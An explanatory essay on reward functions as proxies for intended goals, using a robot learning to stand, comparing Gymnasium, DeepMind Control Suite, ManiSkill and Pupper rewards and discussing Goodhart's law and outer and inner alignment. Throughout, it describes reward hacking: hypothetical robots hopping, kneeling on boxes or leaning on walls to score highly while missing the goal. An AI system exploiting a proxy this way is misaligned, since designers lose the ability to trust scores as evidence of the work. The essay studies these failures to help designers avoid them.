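# Reward functions as proxies for intended goals: the example of a robot learning to stand

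## Goals, rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. The reward function is the rule, usually a short piece of code, that computes the reward at each moment. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models. For some tasks the right reward function is obvious. A chess program can get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, because its designer wants it to win. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write the wanted behaviour as a formula, so the designer picks something related that a computer can measure. Researchers call such a reward function a proxy.

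A robot learning to stand illustrates this substitution. The robot is humanoid, has motors at its joints, and starts each attempt lying on its back. Its designer wants it to get up and stay on its feet. The code uses the height of the robot's head above the floor as the reward, rather than testing whether it is standing, on the reasonable assumption that a robot with its head high up is on its feet.

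### The learning loop

Training runs in short time steps, and each step goes through the same cycle.

1. The sensors report an observation, such as the angles and speeds of the joints and the tilt of the trunk.
2. The policy, which is the learner's rule for choosing actions from observations, selects an action. For the robot an action is a set of motor forces. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, so the same observation can lead to different movements on different attempts.
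3. Physics, or a simulator, carries the robot into its next state.
4. The reward function turns the result into a single number.
5. A new observation arrives and the cycle repeats until the attempt, or episode, ends.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an episode lasts only four steps and the reward is the height of the head in metres. On one attempt, the robot sits up at once and stays sitting, with its head at 0.7 metres for all four steps, so the return is 2.8. On another, it rolls onto its front, which keeps its head at 0.2 metres for two steps, and then stands with its head at 1.4 metres for the last two, so the return is 3.2. The second attempt has the higher return although its first two rewards are lower. The algorithm works with returns instead of single rewards because getting up takes some movements that do not raise the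 head.

The algorithm then adjusts the policy. Policy gradient methods, a common family, do this by comparing each return with an average, here 3.0. Getting up scored 0.2 above the average and sitting scored 0.2 below, so the algorithm changes the network's weights to make the actions for getting up slightly more probable and those for sitting slightly less probable. Over repeated attempts, often millions, the policy gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher returns.

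Designers often count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. With γ at 0.5, rewards more than a few steps away count for almost nothing. The sitting attempt is then worth 1.31 and the attempt that ends on two feet only 0.83, so training would favour the robot that sits. Practical values of γ are much closer to 1, but the example shows that the choice of discount can change which behaviour training favours. Because the policy and the world both involve chance, the algorithm is designed to increase the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

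### What reaches the algorithm

The designer's goal can affect what the robot learns only through the reward. The adjustment above used no information about the goal except the figures 2.8 and 3.2. A programmer could rename the reward function from "stand up" to "function 7" and the robot would learn the same movements. If someone hung the robot from a hook with its head at 1.4 metres, the code would return the same reward as if the robot were balancing on its feet with its head at that height.

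Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, describe machine learning systems as obeying the letter of their designer's rules but not the spirit. This is slightly misleading for the robot, because it suggests that the robot could have consulted the designer's intent and chose to ignore it. Training gives the robot only a height in metres, with no separate information about the goal that height is meant to represent.

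The mathematics also separates the world from the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) starts from a decision process without a reward function: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action changes the state, the possible starting states, and a discount factor. Any reward function can then be added. The same robot on the same floor can train with a reward for head height, distance crawled or lying still, and the physics does not determine which.

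### Intended goal, true reward, proxy reward

The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the system to do, even if no one has put it into words. The *true reward*, r*, is a hypothetical reward function that ranks behaviour exactly as the designer would. The *proxy reward*, r̂ (read "r-hat"), is the reward function used in training. Only r̂ exists as code. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take r* to be too complex to codify exactly, and Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call the designer's true objective unobservable. Theorists use r* in their equations to define what it would mean for training to go well or badly.

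The reward hypothesis, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name as the idea underlying much of reinforcement learning, gives some support for assuming that r* exists. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it implies only that a suitable reward function exists, which is little help to someone who has to write one.

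Marklund and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of information. Suppose the designer conveys their preferences in a message of k bits, and the learner's reward function depends on those preferences only through the message. The message can pick out at most 2ᵏ different reward functions, so a short one omits most of the distinctions the designer would make. "Use the height of the head" is a very short message that doesn't specify where the feet go, how much the body sways, how hard the motors work, or whether the robot is holding on to the furniture.

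A programmer can write a proxy by hand, or a computer can learn one from human feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists both origins and notes that the feedback may be noisy or inconsistent. A learned reward function is still a proxy, r̂, rather than the intended reward, r*.

People can often recognise bad standing on sight without being able to define good standing, so in practice designers bring the reward function closer to the intended goal by watching the robot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a cycle in which the designer specifies a reward function r̂, trains the system, watches what it does, and edits r̂ to remove whatever encouraged unwanted behaviour. They conjecture that this can eventually produce usable reward functions, but call the process slow and ad hoc.

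### When a proxy counts as wrong

A proxy can give the wrong reward for some behaviour without doing harm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call r̂ misspecified if the best policy under r̂ earns less true return than the best policy under r*. To apply this definition to the robot, suppose that r* had been written down and gave 1 for each step on two feet and 0 for every other step. Suppose also that the robot can only make the two attempts described earlier.

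| Behaviour | Proxy return, γ = 1 | True return, γ = 1 | Proxy return, γ = 0.5 | True return, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sits up and stays there | 2.8 | 0 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Rolls over, then gets to its feet | 3.2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Without a discount, both the true reward function and the proxy r̂ rank getting up first. The proxy gives sitting half as much reward per step as standing, although the designer considers sitting worthless. This is a large error, but training on r̂ still favours standing. At γ = 0.5, the same proxy becomes misspecified because it ranks sitting first, and sitting has a true return of zero.

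*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures the error differently, as the gap r̂ − r* at each state and action. It locates reward hacking, meaning high proxy reward from behaviour that fails the intended goal, wherever r̂ is far larger than r*. This gap depends on the units. For the sitting robot it is 0.7 in metres and 70 in centimetres, although the ranking of behaviours is the same. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing whole policies, and they call two reward functions equivalent if both put every policy in the same order. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also informally describes reward hacking in terms of performance, as good according to r̂ and poor according to r*, which is a safer way to think about it than the size of the gap.

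A robot's failure to stand isn't always evidence of a flawed reward function. Rudner and Toner distinguish between the *ideal specification* (what the designer wants), the *design specification* (the proxy in the code) and the *revealed specification* (what the system does). In their example, a robot should ideally move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The code might instead encourage it to keep a certain distance from other objects and penalize it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot's behavior can differ from the ideal because the code captured the designer's intent poorly, or because the robot never learned to do what the code rewards.

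The standing robot can fail in either way. Marklund and colleagues remark that a humanoid with an untrained network will most likely fall over and lie there. Its head is then near the floor, so its proxy return is low. The result is bad under both r̂ and r*, so this is a failure of learning. If the proxy return is high and the designer is still unhappy, the proxy may be at fault. It therefore helps to check the return first when investigating a failed training run.

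### Goodhart's law

The worry about proxies is older than learning robots. In its popular form, Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed the idea in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. They apply the term to cases where people optimise a metric so far that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful.

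While the robot lies on its back, raising its head and getting up are nearly the same task, so rewarding head height also teaches it to get up. Once it is upright, standing better adds hardly any height, and it can raise its head further only by going on tiptoe, jumping or climbing on something. The designer trusted head height as a proxy because it works for ordinary postures such as lying, sitting and standing, but training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it is unusual.

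The popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong because it drops Goodhart's "tend to". A chess program rewarded for winning also has a measure as its target, but the measure stays good because winning is the goal. Goodhart's law is a warning about cases where the measure and the goal differ.

### Outer alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "outer alignment" for the problem of removing the gap between the base objective, which is used to select a system in training, and the programmers' intended goal. The paper contrasts this with inner alignment. A trained network may itself come to search for actions that score well by some internal objective, and inner alignment is the problem of making that internal objective match the base objective. In the robot example, outer alignment concerns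 whether head height is an adequate substitute for standing, while inner alignment concerns whether training on head height yields a robot that pursues head height.

Outer alignment means that a system's objective matches what its designer intended, whether that intention is good or bad. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent.

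Hubinger and colleagues note that the base objective in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. This depends on the reward function, but also on the discount, the length of an episode and the robot's starting positions. In the four-step example, the discount alone determined whether the best policy sat or stood. Someone who reads only the reward code can therefore miss an outer alignment problem.

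## Paying a robot for the height of its head

Engineers routinely train robots to stand by rewarding them for height. The idea appears in university exercises, simulators and benchmarks for comparing learning algorithms, and no one person seems to have invented it. For example, in Holodeck's *Playroom StandFromStanding*, a simulated android receives reward based on the position of its head. It starts on its feet, so it receives some reward immediately. Published versions differ in what they measure, how they scale it and what they combine it with, and these choices have large effects.

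### A robot dog with a target height

Pupper is a small four-legged robot that students train in a Stanford University course. In Stanford CS 123's *Lab 5*, a simulated Pupper starts from a sitting pose, and the students write the few lines of code that reward it for standing up. The handout proposes a straightforward way to do this, which is to make the height of the body large:

r = h

Here h is the height of the body above the ground. The simulator runs 2,000 copies of the robot at once, and training runs for up to 500 rounds of adjustment. According to the handout, Pupper stands still with its body off the ground if the first policy succeeds, but students shouldn't worry if it falls over. They then have to describe and explain the behaviour they see.

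The reward r = h could train the robot to hop instead of stand. Suppose, for illustration, that a normal stance puts the body at 0.15 metres, so standing earns 0.15 a step. Stretching the legs until the body is at 0.18 metres earns 0.18, and hopping between 0.15 and 0.25 earns about 0.2 on average. If the motors are strong enough, training favours the hop, because r = h sets no target height.

The second version of the exercise adds a target height:

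r = −(h − target)²

The reward is now zero at the target and negative everywhere else. With the target at 0.15 metres, a crouch at 0.05 and the top of a hop at 0.25 both get a reward of −0.01, so overshooting is penalised as much as falling short. According to the handout, Pupper should stand up and be stable after about 200 to 300 rounds.

Squaring the distance also makes the reward steep far from the target and shallow close to it. A robot 10 centimetres too low increases its reward by 0.0019 when it rises one centimetre, while a robot one centimetre too low gains only 0.0001 by closing the whole gap. Training therefore gives the robot a strong incentive to get up but only a weak one to correct a slight sag.

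The target height removes the incentive to keep going up, but the reward still depends only on height. Pupper would earn the same reward of zero with one leg folded or its nose tipped towards the floor, as long as its body stayed at the target height. The designer also has to know the right height in advance, because a target three centimetres too low would make a permanent crouch the highest-scoring policy.

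The code also has a line that prevents the robot from getting more reward by standing on a mound. It computes h as the height of the body minus the measured height of the ground. A reward for height above a fixed floor doesn't prevent this.

Students then load the policy onto the physical Pupper, with a warning to expect unexpected behaviour. For the next task, walking, the handout adds a penalty on torque (the turning force at the joints) to make the motion safer and smoother. Rewards for full-sized machines have many more terms. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes one such reward, used to teach a physical humanoid to get up.

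### Torso height as a benchmark

Gymnasium is a widely used collection of reinforcement learning tasks. One of them, which Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* documents, has a simulated humanoid that starts on the ground and is supposed to stand up and stay up. It has 17 motorised joints, and an episode always lasts 1,000 steps. The reward at each step is

r = z/Δt + 1 − control cost − impact cost

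where z is the height of the middle of the torso and Δt is a short interval of time. The control cost is 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor torques, each of which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The impact cost is a very small multiple of the squared contact forces on the body, with a ceiling of 10. The constant 1 has no effect on which behaviour scores best, because the robot receives it at every step whatever it does.

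The Farama Foundation explains that the first term depends on how high the torso is after the action, regardless of how far it has risen since the previous step. The term can look like a reward for moving upwards because it divides a height by a time, which gives a speed. Rewarding height suits a task that includes staying up. If the code rewarded each step's rise instead, the rewards would add up to the final height minus the starting height, and a robot that got up just before the end would get as much as one that got up at once. Because the code rewards height itself, the robot gets less reward for every step it spends on the floor.

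The reason for the division is in Gym's *Humanoid Standup*, the documentation of an earlier release. There Δt is the length of a single frame of the simulation, and the purpose is to "inflate rewards a little for faster learning". The humanoid's model uses frames of 0.003 seconds, so the division multiplies the height by 333. (Farama's page gives Δt as 0.05 seconds, but a published score discussed below would then put the torso eight metres above the floor.)

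According to Gym, the torso starts at a height of 0.105 metres, which gives a reward of 35 per step. At 1.4 metres, roughly its height when the humanoid is upright, the reward is 467 per step. The other reward terms can also be converted into height by calculating how far the torso would have to rise or sink to change the reward by the same amount.

| Term | Largest size per step | Height worth the same |
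|---|---|---|
| Torso at 1.4 m | 467 | 1.4 m |
| Impact cost | 10 | 3 cm |
| Constant | 1 | 3 mm |
| Control cost | 0.27 | 0.8 mm |

The last figure comes from running every motor at its limit, which gives 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.27. That effort lowers the reward by as much as letting the torso sink by less than a millimetre. A robot that trembled violently with its torso held high would therefore score almost the same as one that stood still.

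The division by Δt causes this imbalance. With the height left in metres, the penalty for maximum effort would have equalled the reward for 27 centimetres of height, enough to influence how the robot moves. The division multiplies only the height term by 333, so the other terms become 333 times less important in comparison, whereas changing the units of the whole reward would have kept their relative importance the same. The documentation presents the division as an aid to learning, but it also determines how much the designer appears to care about effort.

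The weak penalty may not have troubled anyone. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises people adapting similar tasks to their own robots to start with a control-cost weight of zero and increase it as needed. Effort matters less in simulation, where motors don't overheat and gears don't break.

### Reading a score of 162,389

The scale of this reward makes its scores hard to interpret. Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing HumanoidStandup-v2* describes a policy trained on an older version of the task for 10 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method. The policy's mean return was 162,389, with a spread of 1,182.

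The reward averages 162.4 a step. Subtracting the constant 1 and multiplying by 0.003 seconds gives an average torso height of 0.48 metres. The two penalties could have lowered the reward by at most 10.3 a step, and adding that back raises the estimate only to 0.52 metres. So the torso was on average about half a metre up, well below standing height. I calculated these heights from the reward because Hugging Face doesn't report them.

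For comparison, a robot that lay on the floor for the first 200 steps (three seconds of simulated time) and then kept its torso at 1.4 metres would score about 381,000.

An average height of half a metre would fit a robot that sat up and stayed there, or one that stood for 30 per cent of the episode and lay down for the rest. The spread is less than 1 per cent of the mean, which makes a steady posture more likely than repeated falls. Sitting is plausible because it is stable and the first movements needed to get up often lower the torso.

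The low score suggests that the agent failed to learn, because a robot on its feet would have earned far more. The agent is also old, so its score is weak evidence of what current methods can do. But a reader who sees only "162,389" and doesn't know the length of a frame could easily mistake it for a success.

### A reward with a ceiling

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents a collection of simulated tasks whose scores are meant to be easy to interpret. In one task, a humanoid with 21 joints has to stand. This humanoid and Gymnasium's both descend from a model that Tassa, Erez and Todorov introduced in 2012, but their rewards are quite different. Almost every reward in the suite lies between 0 and 1, with values near 1 at or close to the goal. An episode has 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000.

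The formula is visible in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, which adapts the suite's humanoid to another simulator. It multiplies four factors:

r = height × uprightness × stillness × small control

All four rely on a function called `tolerance`. A designer gives this function a measurement, a range of acceptable values and a margin. It returns 1 if the measurement is inside the range. Outside the range, the value falls smoothly with distance, at a rate set by the margin. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, the value by default follows one side of a bell curve and reaches 0.1 at a distance of one margin.

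For height, the measurement is the height of the head. The acceptable range starts at 1.4 metres and has no upper limit, and the margin is a quarter of 1.4, or 0.35 metres. If the head is at height h, below 1.4 metres, the code first expresses the shortfall in margins:

d = (1.4 − h) / 0.35

It then computes exp(−½(ds)²), where s = √(−2 ln 0.1). This simplifies to

height factor = 0.1^(d²)

| Height of head | Shortfall in margins, d | Height factor |
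|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m or more | 0 | 1 |
| 1.225 m | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1.05 m | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 m | 2 | 0.0001 |

The plain head-height reward gave half as much for sitting, with the head at 0.7 metres, as for standing. With the tolerance function, sitting gets at most one ten-thousandth of the reward for standing. The function also has a ceiling, so a head at 2 metres gets the same reward as one at 1.4 metres, whereas Pupper's squared distance penalises overshooting.

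The disadvantage is that the reward is almost flat near the floor. Raising the head from 0.1 to 0.3 metres increases the height factor thousands of times, from about 10⁻¹⁴ to about 10⁻¹⁰, but both values are so close to zero that a learning algorithm can hardly use the difference. Gymnasium's reward increases by 67 per step when the torso rises by the same 20 centimetres.

### The other three factors

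The code computes **uprightness** from the cosine of the angle between the torso and the vertical. The cosine is 1 for an upright torso, 0 for a horizontal one and −1 for one that is upside down. Any cosine of 0.9 or more, which allows a lean of about 26 degrees, gives the maximum factor of 1. Below that, the factor falls linearly to 0 when the torso is upside down, so a robot flat on its back still gets 0.53.

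**Stillness** depends on how fast the robot's centre of mass moves horizontally. The code scores the two horizontal directions separately, with a margin of 2 metres per second, and averages the results. A robot drifting at 1 metre per second along one axis gets 0.78. The factor would never fall below a half at any speed along that axis, because the robot's speed in the other direction would still be zero, which scores 1. The code ignores vertical speed, so a robot that jumps on the spot counts as perfectly still.

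**Small control** depends on the motor commands, which run from −1 to 1. The code averages 1 minus the square of each command, then rescales the result to between 0.8 and 1. Maximum effort therefore reduces the reward by a fifth. In Gymnasium's version, it reduces the reward by about 0.06 per cent when the robot's torso is at 1.4 metres.

Multiplying the factors requires a robot to satisfy all of them at once. A robot that lies motionless on its back with its motors off has a height factor of practically zero, an uprightness of 0.53, and a stillness and small control of 1 each. If the code averaged the four, the robot would receive a respectable 0.63 per step for doing nothing, whereas multiplying them gives it practically zero. Tassa and colleagues point out that both methods keep the reward between 0 and 1, so the format of the suite permits either.

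The suite's simpler bodies have simpler standing rewards. A one-legged hopper earns reward for bringing its torso to a minimum height, and a two-legged walker confined to a plane earns it for reaching a minimum height and keeping its torso upright. For the humanoid, the designers raise the desired horizontal speed from 0 to 1 metre per second for walking and 10 for running. Tassa and colleagues note that many styles of movement solve these tasks, including running backwards or sideways. They consider this an advantage because it lets researchers study how algorithms settle on different solutions. Someone who wanted the robot to run like a person would see it as a gap in the reward.

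### What the scores establish

Tassa and colleagues trained several learning algorithms on the standing task for 100 million steps each. All of them used the same reward function.

| Algorithm | Input | Mean return out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| D4PG | Positions and speeds of the body | 946.5 |
| DDPG | Positions and speeds of the body | 642.6 |
| A3C | Positions and speeds of the body | 6.0 |
| D4PG | Camera images | 8.6 |

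A3C's score of 6.0 is equivalent to six perfect steps in a thousand. The reward function can't fully explain this low score, because D4PG learned to score highly with the same function. The flat region near the floor may have made the task harder for the weaker methods, although that can't be confirmed from the scores alone. D4PG nearly failed when it had to work from camera images.

The high score is more informative about posture than Gymnasium's 162,389. The other three factors cannot exceed 1, so a mean reward of 0.947 requires a mean height factor of at least 0.947. If the robot had earned that amount evenly over the episode, its head would have been above 1.34 metres throughout. It probably earned less while getting into position and then came closer to the maximum. Either way, its head must have been high for most of the episode, though the score doesn't show where its feet were.

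Tassa and colleagues, who designed the suite, write that it is surprisingly easy to create tasks that can be "solved by very different strategies than expected". They call these strategies cheats. To find them, they ran a variety of learning algorithms on every task and revised the designs until the physics was stable and they could no longer find exploits. They also required at least one algorithm to solve each benchmark task correctly. This testing is reasonable, but it can uncover only the cheats that those algorithms found.

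Checking also involves looking at the robot. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, describe a viewer that plays back the simulation and lets a person push objects with a mouse. Their example loads the standing humanoid. They call such visual debugging "often critical" when a learner exploits a flaw in the simulated physics, since the reward may be high just when something has gone wrong.

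A designer can also rule out unwanted postures outside the reward formula. In ManiSkill's version, the humanoid begins upright, with its torso at 1.3 metres, and the code flags a failure when the torso falls below 0.7 metres or rises above 2 metres. The programmers also switched off contact between the floor and every body part except the feet, so if the robot tried to kneel, its knees would pass through the ground. The four-factor reward is the same as before, but the robot no longer has to get up and has fewer ways to stand badly.

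The same software library has a much simpler standing reward for models of two commercial humanoids made by Unitree. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.humanoid.humanoid_stand*, the robot earns reward when a check called `is_standing` passes and nothing when it fails, and only the calculation behind that name affects training.

### Seven postures under three rewards

The differences are easier to see when all three formulas apply to the same body. The table uses the robot from the earlier example, whose head is at 1.4 metres when it stands, and assumes that the middle of its torso is 0.2 metres lower. For this robot, Pupper's second reward has a target torso height of 1.2 metres. The cases are hypothetical, and the heights are assumed and measured from the floor. The figures leave out the penalties for effort and impact and assume no horizontal movement.

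| Posture | Torso, head (m) | Squared distance from target | Gymnasium | Control Suite | Would a person call it standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on the floor | 1.20, 1.40 | 0 | 401 | 1.00 | Yes |
| At the top of a jump | 1.50, 1.70 | −0.09 | 501 | 1.00 | No |
| On tiptoe | 1.25, 1.45 | −0.0025 | 418 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Leaning on a wall at 10 degrees | 1.18, 1.38 | −0.0004 | 394 | 0.99 | Probably |
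| Kneeling upright | 0.80, 1.00 | −0.16 | 268 | 0.05 | No |
| Standing on a 0.3 m box | 1.50, 1.70 | −0.09 | 501 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Kneeling upright on a 0.4 m box | 1.20, 1.40 | 0 | 401 | 1.00 | No |

Gymnasium's reward gives a kneeling robot two-thirds as much as a standing one. It gives more for standing on tiptoe than for an ordinary stance, and even more for standing on the box. The Control Suite's reward handles kneeling on the floor much better, giving it only 0.05, and adds no bonus for extra height. But both it and the squared distance give kneeling on a box the best possible score, because the torso is upright, the robot is still and the head is at the right height.

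It would help to subtract the height of whatever surface is under the robot, as Pupper's code does on uneven ground. Kneeling on the box would then score the same as kneeling on the floor, and likewise for standing. Both the squared distance and the Control Suite's reward would match a person's judgment about the boxes. This would take some care to implement, because the program has to identify the box as a supporting surface.

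Subtracting the surface's height wouldn't deal with jumping. At the top of a jump, the Control Suite's robot still gets the full reward for that step. But it has to bend its legs to take off and land, which brings its head below 1.4 metres, and it works its motors harder than a standing robot. Over a whole episode, continuous jumping would therefore probably earn somewhat less than standing. Gymnasium's reward has no ceiling and almost no penalty for effort, so jumping could earn more than standing there if the robot spent enough of each cycle in the air.

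A sensible extra term in the reward function can make leaning on a wall score higher than standing freely. Suppose that standing freely takes motor commands of 0.5 at every joint, while a robot propped against a wall can switch its motors off. The small-control factor is then 0.95 for the free-standing robot and 1 for the leaning one. After multiplying by the other factors, the reward per step is 0.95 for standing freely and 0.99 for leaning. The designer added the small-control factor to discourage wasteful movement, but with a wall in reach it would also encourage the robot to lean.

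In the ManiSkill benchmark, the robot can't lean on a wall, kneel on a box or hold on to anything, because the scene contains only the humanoid and a flat floor 500 metres wide. The reward function therefore doesn't need to account for support from furniture. An engineer who reused the code in a furnished room would have to decide whether a robot leaning on a wall counts as standing, but the formula would give it 0.99 either way.

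## What standing is, and whether a reward can state it

The engineer needs a definition of standing to decide whether a leaning robot counts. A reasonable first definition is that something stands if its feet carry its weight, it is balanced, it can stay up, and nothing else supports it. Researchers who study children's movement have had to make these conditions measurable, and their definitions are often stricter than a height threshold.

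### Four conditions and some hard cases

*Newly Standing Infants Increase Postural Stability When Performing a Supra-Postural Task* used a force plate, a floor panel that measures how hard a body presses on it, to time when infants stood independently. Each stance was timed from when the plate's upward force matched the infant's weight until that force started to drop, because the infant's body was then accelerating towards the ground. The researchers checked these times against video, and a second coder checked half of them. The coders agreed to within a quarter of a second on 85 per cent of the starting times.

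A force plate would also detect that a robot was hanging from a hoist. The Unitree G1, the humanoid that Huang and colleagues taught to get up, has a mass of 35 kilograms and weighs about 343 newtons. If a hoist pulls it upwards with 200 newtons, the plate registers only 143. But the plate registers the full 343 when the robot is lying on it, so the designer has to measure the force through the feet alone. They also have to measure it moment by moment, because the average force from a robot hopping on the spot equals its weight.

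A motionless body is balanced if its centre of mass is above its base of support, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. Infants find balancing difficult, according to *Exploring Task-Specific Independent Standing in 3- to 5-Month-Old Infants*, because their large heads and short feet put a high centre of mass over a small base. Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground and its toes are 0.1 metres further forward. If its joints don't move, it topples if it leans forward more than about 8 degrees.

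A robot with its joints locked can meet this condition, as a shop mannequin does, but it can't recover from a hard push by shifting its weight or taking a step. Before the push, a locked robot and an actively balancing one could have the same posture and the same forces under their feet. To tell them apart, someone has to push them or wait to see whether they stay up. Huang and colleagues tested their robot by hitting it with a 3-kilogram ball.

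How long someone must stay upright to count as able to stand is a matter of choice. *Onasemnogene abeparvovec for presymptomatic infants with three copies of SMN2*, a drug trial for a muscle-wasting disease, required three seconds of independent standing, confirmed on video, and all 15 children managed it. In *Contemporary Normative Values for Five Common Static Standing Tasks*, eight-year-olds stood unsupported on a firm floor for 120 seconds on average and two-year-olds for 37, so the average two-year-old would not meet a one-minute requirement.

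Researchers also disagree about whether standing with support counts as standing. *Revised North Star Ambulatory Assessment for Young Boys with Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* gives two points for standing still and upright with heels flat for three seconds, one point for standing with some compensation, such as being on tiptoe, and none if the child needs any support. *Sitting and standing performance in a total population of children*, a study of cerebral palsy, reports that 65 per cent of the children stood without support, 31 per cent stood with support or assistive devices, and 4 per cent could not stand. A child who needed crutches would score zero for standing on the North Star scale but would probably count as standing with support in the cerebral palsy study.

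| Case | Feet carry the full weight | Balanced on the feet alone | Recovers from a push | No outside support | Would a person call it standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on crutches | No | Not always | Usually | No | Yes |
| Robot on a hoist, feet touching the floor | No | Not always | Yes, because of the hoist | No | No |
| Robot with locked joints | Yes | Yes | Only from a gentle one | Yes | Perhaps |

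The person on crutches and the robot on the hoist get almost the same answers, yet most people would say that only the person is standing. This is probably because the person is holding themselves up with the crutches, whereas the robot would hang there even with its motors off.

No version of the four conditions matches the ordinary meaning of "standing" in every case, but a designer may not need one that does, because the right definition depends on what the standing is for. A warehouse robot that needs both hands for boxes is no use on crutches, while a physiotherapist might consider a patient standing on crutches a success.

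### Wishes that nobody writes down

The designer also wants things that are not part of standing, such as avoiding damage to the floor and the motors. Huang and colleagues found that training with reward functions alone tended to produce violent, jerky movements, in which the robot hit the ground hard or bounced rapidly. A robot that got up this way could still satisfy all four conditions once it was on its feet. In outdoor tests, their robot sometimes failed because it collided with its surroundings as it rose from a seat.

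A designer who remembers to account for damage to the floor must still decide how much a scratch matters compared with getting up a second sooner. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier paper on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) offers an explanation for why competent designers leave such wishes out. It describes a designer who has a set of expectations and uses their own understanding of the task and the robot to choose a reward function that they believe will produce only policies that meet those expectations. The reward function is misspecified if at least one optimal policy for the actual robot violates an expectation. For example, a designer might reward body height because they believe the motors are too weak for jumping. Their reasoning is sound, but the robot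 may hop if its motors are stronger than the designer thinks.

The paper also proves that in some cases no single reward function meets the designer's expectations both in the world they imagine and in the world where the robot operates. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the true reward r* as one fixed function, as theorists usually do.

### Success tests are proxies too

After training, researchers need a way to decide whether it worked. This success test is distinct from both the intended goal and the training reward, although the three often overlap in practice.

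| Task | Intended goal | Training reward | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium's Humanoid Standup | Stand up, then keep standing | Mostly torso height | No separate test in the reward code; users compare returns |
| HoST, the method of Huang and colleagues | Get up from many postures and stay up | Many terms, including the heights of the head and base | Base above a target height until the episode ends |
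| ManiSkill's Unitree robots | Keep standing | `is_standing` | `is_standing` |

HoST counts an episode as a success if the robot's base, the main link of its body, rises above 0.7 metres (0.6 metres on slopes) and stays there for the rest of the episode. The robot is 1.32 metres tall and an episode lasts ten seconds. This test is itself a proxy for standing, since it doesn't measure the force under the feet or contact with other objects. Some episodes begin with the robot propped against a wall, and a robot that pushed itself up and kept leaning would pass if its base were high enough. The rule as stated also has no minimum duration, so a robot that first rose above 0.7 metres in the last tenth of a second would pass.

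Huang and colleagues acknowledge that how to evaluate standing up is "an open question". Besides height, they measure how far the feet move after the robot reaches the target height, how jerkily its joints move and how much energy it uses to get up. These measurements can reveal problems that can't be seen from height alone. Without a limit on the size of its actions, for instance, the simulated robot still learned to stand up, but its jerkiness score on flat ground was 9.52 instead of 2.90. The physical robot doesn't measure its height, so somebody presumably judged success in the real trials by watching.

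In ManiSkill's task, the reward and the success test are the same line of code. If `is_standing` wrongly accepts some posture during training, it will also accept it during evaluation, and a perfect score won't reveal the error. The program also checks whether the robot has fallen, but discards the result and counts any robot that isn't standing as a failure.

Other simulators check for falling instead. LocoMuJoCo's *Unitree H1* ends an episode when the robot's orientation, centre-of-mass height and back-joint angle indicate that it has begun to fall. BEHAVIOR's *Falling* checks whether the robot has dropped at least 3 centimetres below the floor or toppled over. A robot that sat down carefully with its back straight would pass BEHAVIOR's check, even though it was no longer standing.

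A success test is more informative when it uses measurements that the reward function doesn't. If the function rewards height, a force plate is a better check than a second height sensor. But the force plate becomes less informative if the designer keeps editing the reward function until the robot passes, because the designer is then using the test to select policies.

The distinction between ideal, design and revealed specifications, which Rudner and Toner use, comes from a 2018 article by Ortega, Maini and others at DeepMind. Analytics India Magazine summarises the three as the designer's wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. A success test measures only part of the behaviour. Suppose the reward and the test both use head height, and the robot kneels on a box. Its behaviour fits the blueprint and passes the test, so neither the reward nor the test result shows that the robot has failed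 to do what the designer wished.

### The reward hypothesis

Suppose the designer knew exactly what they wanted, including how much they cared about the floor. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, they could express it as maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

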